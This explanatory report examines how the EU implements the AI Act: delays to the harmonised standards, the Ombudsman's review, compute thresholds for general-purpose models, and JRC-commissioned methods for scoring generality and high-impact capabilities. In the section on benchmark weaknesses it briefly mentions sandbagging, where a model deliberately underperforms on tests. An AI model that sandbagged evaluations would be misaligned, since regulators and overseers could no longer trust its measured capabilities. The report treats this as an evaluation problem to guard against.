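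The Commission has given conflicting accounts of who sits on the committee. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry had a majority. In 2026 it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the two counts may have used different categories. The public can't check because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

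The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied with the reply either. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. She closed the case on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, and made several suggestions.

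Her decision covers the Commission's supervision but does not address the larger objection. The Commission can reject a standard that falls short of the Act, and JRC scientists can help it identify such standards. But the Commission says it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. Where the Act allows several answers to a question about rights, JTC 21 can choose one or write a standard that leaves the choice to each provider.

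### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025 and then extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the rest were still in development. A published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed and cited it.

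The postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products. If the remaining standards are not ready by then, providers will have to show compliance without them. The Act allows the European Commission to write substitutes, called common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

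As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

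## How does the JRC help the AI Office decide which models need the strictest rules?

Unlike other developers, providers of GPAI models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office therefore has to decide whether a model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it is among the most advanced. The Act provides definitions and one numerical threshold, but leaves most of the measuring to the Commission.

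The JRC took up the measuring problem after the EU institutions agreed on the final Act in December 2023. An internal study with two outside experts concluded that the chapter on GPAI models needed more scientific work. The JRC then assembled the pool of outside experts who wrote the six external studies of 2025. According to the editors' note in Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), the pool had 15 members, who also commented on the Commission's draft guidelines for GPAI providers.

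### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the Act, the AI Office can presume that a GPAI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A modern AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though developers typically achieve only 20–60% of a chip's top speed in training. At 40% of top speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

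Erben and colleagues favour compute as a proxy mainly because it is practical. A large amount of arithmetic isn't dangerous in itself, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a test of capabilities needs a finished model. Outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Compute is also expensive, so the threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. It also gives regulators some indication of ability, since across 231 language models, those with larger training runs were clearly better at predicting text.

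There are two ways to estimate the total. One multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed achieved. The other uses the model's design:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the result. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. That is nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Because the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, Erben and colleagues want providers to report both results. The AI Office would also have reason to suspect a false report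 if the two were far apart.

Deciding which operations to include is harder. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model, or that produces training material tied to the model's current state. The second category matters for systems such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and learning from it took only about 10¹¹, so counting only the learning would miss over 99% of the computation.

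The experts would leave out reusable synthetic data, which one model generates and developers can use to train many others. But the study acknowledges that a recital in the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities, so a provider who followed the experts on this point could report too little.

### Should the threshold rise?

The link between compute and capability has weakened. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Some models also do extra computation each time they answer a question, which the training total doesn't include. A little extra training after the main run can also greatly improve a model. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a standard maths benchmark rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek used around 20% of the compute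 for its R1 model on this later stage, a share the experts say they would not have predicted a year earlier.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, although these trends could justify lowering it, since models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP keep getting more capable. They wanted to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, not every model above a fixed level of ability. That fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. They feared that a threshold of 10²⁵ would leave the AI Office with too many models to examine, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. They suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year.

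The Commission did not adopt the higher figure in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* confirms that they use 10²⁵ for systemic risk. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act, so they could not have changed a number in it by themselves.

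Evidence from 2026 supports the Commission's caution. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the AI Office could not have presumed that these models had high-impact capabilities and would have needed other evidence for each one. Anthropic did not say how far below 10²⁶ the models were, so the disclosure doesn't prove that a threshold of 10²⁵ would catch them all.

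The disclosure also undermines a premise of the recommendation. Erben and colleagues assumed that compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, though they warned that the evidence was uncertain. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, now writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities. The experts had said this could force the threshold down.

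The concern about the AI Office's workload is still valid, but there are ways to address it besides raising the threshold. The Act lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and it lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The AI Office could keep 10²⁵ as a first filter and use measures of capability to decide which models need the most attention.

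### When is a model general-purpose?

For the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose at all, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose testing its abilities directly. They start from the 14 cognitive abilities that HUMAINT researchers had used to study jobs, and select four:

- attention and search, which means finding the relevant information;
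- comprehension and compositional expression, or understanding and producing meaningful content;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The usual percentage score on a benchmark depends on how hard its questions are. Burden and colleagues therefore rate each task by how much it demands of each ability. A language model assigns the ratings by following written instructions, and an existing collection has ratings for more than 16,000 tasks. Evaluators then run the model on the tasks and group its results by difficulty. When they measure one ability, they set aside tasks that demand more of another. Otherwise a model might fail a simple sum because it could not understand the long contract that contained it.

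The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it solves 80% of reasoning tasks at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its reasoning ability is 4. Burden and colleagues also propose tying the levels to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a task at level 3. They admit that this becomes impractical at higher levels, because checking that only one person in 100,000 can solve a task would take about 100,000 volunteers. Researchers would have to extrapolate from easier tasks instead.

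The last step is to combine the scores for each ability into one. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, while a harmonic mean penalises weaknesses more heavily. The choice hardly mattered for the models in the study. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 5.33 with the ordinary average and 5.19 with the harmonic mean. The pass mark mattered far more. The experts set no official one, but they describe 4.0 as a level that captures the models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their own table, so it would narrowly fail.

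A pass mark of 4.0 would also be much higher than the legislators seem to have intended. One of the Act's recitals suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data in the usual way, should count as general-purpose. Llama 3.2 3B has about three billion parameters but scored only 2.35, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.30. The method may still be a good way to measure generality.

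The Commission chose a simpler test. Its guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The consultation draft had suggested a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025). The trade news site PPC Land reports that the guidelines' eight example models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and used between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

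A provider can apply this rule with a calculator, and it is closer to the recital than a pass mark of 4.0 would be. However, it measures generality only indirectly, and size can be misleading. In the experts' results, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, which its developer had trained to imitate a larger one, scored 4.13, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, scored 3.73. This matters little at the low threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which both models would probably meet, but it matters more when the AI Office is looking for the most advanced models.

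### Scoring the most advanced models

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's benchmark results into one number and compares it with the number for a reference model. Its worked example covers 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult maths problems) and HumanEval (programming).

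The experts first standardise the results. For each benchmark, they subtract the average score of all the models from each model's score, then divide by a measure of how widely the scores vary. This stops a benchmark from dominating just because its scores are more spread out.

They then use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a single combination can capture a lot. Here the first component accounted for 69% of the variation, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability. Standardising and weighting reduce to one formula, in which each score has a multiplier and the total has a fixed deduction of 5.25. For GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, it works like this:

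| Benchmark | GPT-4o's score | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Total after deducting 5.25 | | | 0.98 |

With unrounded multipliers the total is 0.993, which becomes the threshold. Nine of the 33 models reach it and so would have high-impact capabilities. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked first with 3.107, and GPT-4o ranked ninth. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, fell just short of the threshold with 0.942.

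The overall ranking changed little when the experts added random errors to the scores or removed benchmarks and models. But a small change in score can determine whether a model close to a legal threshold crosses it. Under the formula, Mistral Large would have crossed the threshold if its GPQA-diamond score had been 1.6 percentage points higher. A provider in that position would have good reason to dispute the test conditions or to keep its model's score below the threshold.

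The example data contain some obvious errors. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 31st because it repeatedly reached its output limit before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small, older model, supposedly solved 73% of the difficult maths problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the example a proof of concept and say that a real version would need to be much more rigorous. They chose GPT-4o purely for illustration, and by July 2025 they considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic choices.

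### What benchmarks miss

A benchmark stops being useful for this purpose when all the best models get nearly everything right. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest replacing a benchmark once the top three models score within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought HumanEval had plausibly reached saturation by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro might be close. They also recommend updating the whole method every six months.

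The proposal's one-point rule may be too strict to catch the problem. The best HumanEval score in the data was 97%, so the benchmark would have stayed in use despite the researchers' doubts about it. If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will never come within a point of 100%. The regulator could lower the maximum to allow for such errors, but only after someone had found them. Models have improved so much since early 2025 that the four benchmarks are unlikely to separate the best models of late 2026 reliably. The proposal also includes two harder tests in which a model works as an agent, fixing software and building machine-learning systems, but the worked example left them out.

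JRC scientists have also criticised benchmarks. Maria Eriksson, Emilia Gómez and David Fernández Llorca, who edited the study on high-impact capabilities, co-wrote *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation. Erben and colleagues refer to it when they discuss benchmark thresholds, and also list several weaknesses of benchmarks. Results can change with the wording of a prompt, and most benchmarks cover a narrow field. A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. Developers can also make a model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

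The external studies differ on how to respond. Burden and colleagues reject simple averages across benchmarks because the questions differ in difficulty. Hobbhahn and colleagues combine benchmark-level scores, and offer a simplified version that is close to a plain average. Standardising puts the scores on a common scale, but it can't show whether a model failed the easy questions or the hard ones. Burden and colleagues' method would give the AI Office more information, but Hobbhahn and colleagues' method would be faster.

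General capability is only part of the risk. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes also considering tests for specific harms, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but acknowledges that many of these tests are still immature.

The Joint Research Centre's external study on reach deals with models that could do harm because so many people use them, for example by spreading a political bias. It proposes that providers report monthly user numbers and suggests that reach should count as a factor only when a model has millions of users. The Act already presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users.

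*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging how much a modified model has changed by comparing its behaviour with the original's, or by estimating the change from facts such as the compute used to modify it. It leaves policymakers to decide how much change makes a model new.

### How much testing is proportionate?

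Thorough tests are expensive, and the AI Office can't demand every possible test of every model. In February 2026, staff of the AI Office and the JRC published a paper on this problem in *Science*. They judge an evaluation by whether it is suitable, necessary and balanced, the same criteria used in EU law to decide whether a public measure is proportionate.

A test of whether a model could help an amateur break into a company's network has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security would not be suitable, because a model can know the terminology without being able to carry out an attack. A realistic simulated network would be more informative, but it would be unnecessary if a cheaper exercise had already shown that the model could not manage the first steps. A test is balanced if what it reveals justifies its cost and any danger it creates. Several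 weeks of expert work might be reasonable for a powerful new model but excessive for a minor update.

Hobbhahn and colleagues apply similar reasoning in their proposal to test models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, which saves its provider the cost of the more demanding ones. But a mistake in the first test can wrongly exempt a model from the rest. In their own data, DeepSeek-R1 scored 50% on MMLU-Pro because of the problem with its token allowance, so it would have skipped the later tests. The AI Office needs to know that the cheaper test worked before it decides that a more expensive one is unnecessary.
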